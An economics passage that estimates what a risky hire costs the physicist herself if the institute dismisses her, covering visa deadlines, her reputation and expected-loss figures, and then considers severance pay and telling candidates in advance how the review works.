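These sums leave out the physicist's own losses. She may have given up a secure post and moved her family to take the job. If she is in the United States on an H-1B visa, she usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. In a small field, other employers will hear that the institute dismissed her and may assume she is a poor researcher. They will often be mistaken. If the institute's judgement is wrong a quarter of the time, one in four of the people it dismisses was a good researcher.

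Suppose that 100 in the example stands for $150,000 and that losing the job costs her six months' pay, or $75,000. With an even chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $37,500. The institute expects to gain 40, or $60,000, by hiring her instead of the safe candidate, so her expected loss is more than half its expected gain. In Lazear's theory, competition raises risky workers' starting pay, which would offset some of her loss, but an institute with a fixed salary scale won't offer higher pay.

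The employer can offer severance pay instead. Three months' salary for each person it dismisses would cost an average of $18,750 per uncertain hire, less than a third of the expected gain. Before candidates accept, it can also tell them how many earlier hires it kept, what the review will cover, and when it will decide. Someone with a family to support may then prefer a safer job, while a recent graduate with savings may be glad to take the risk.
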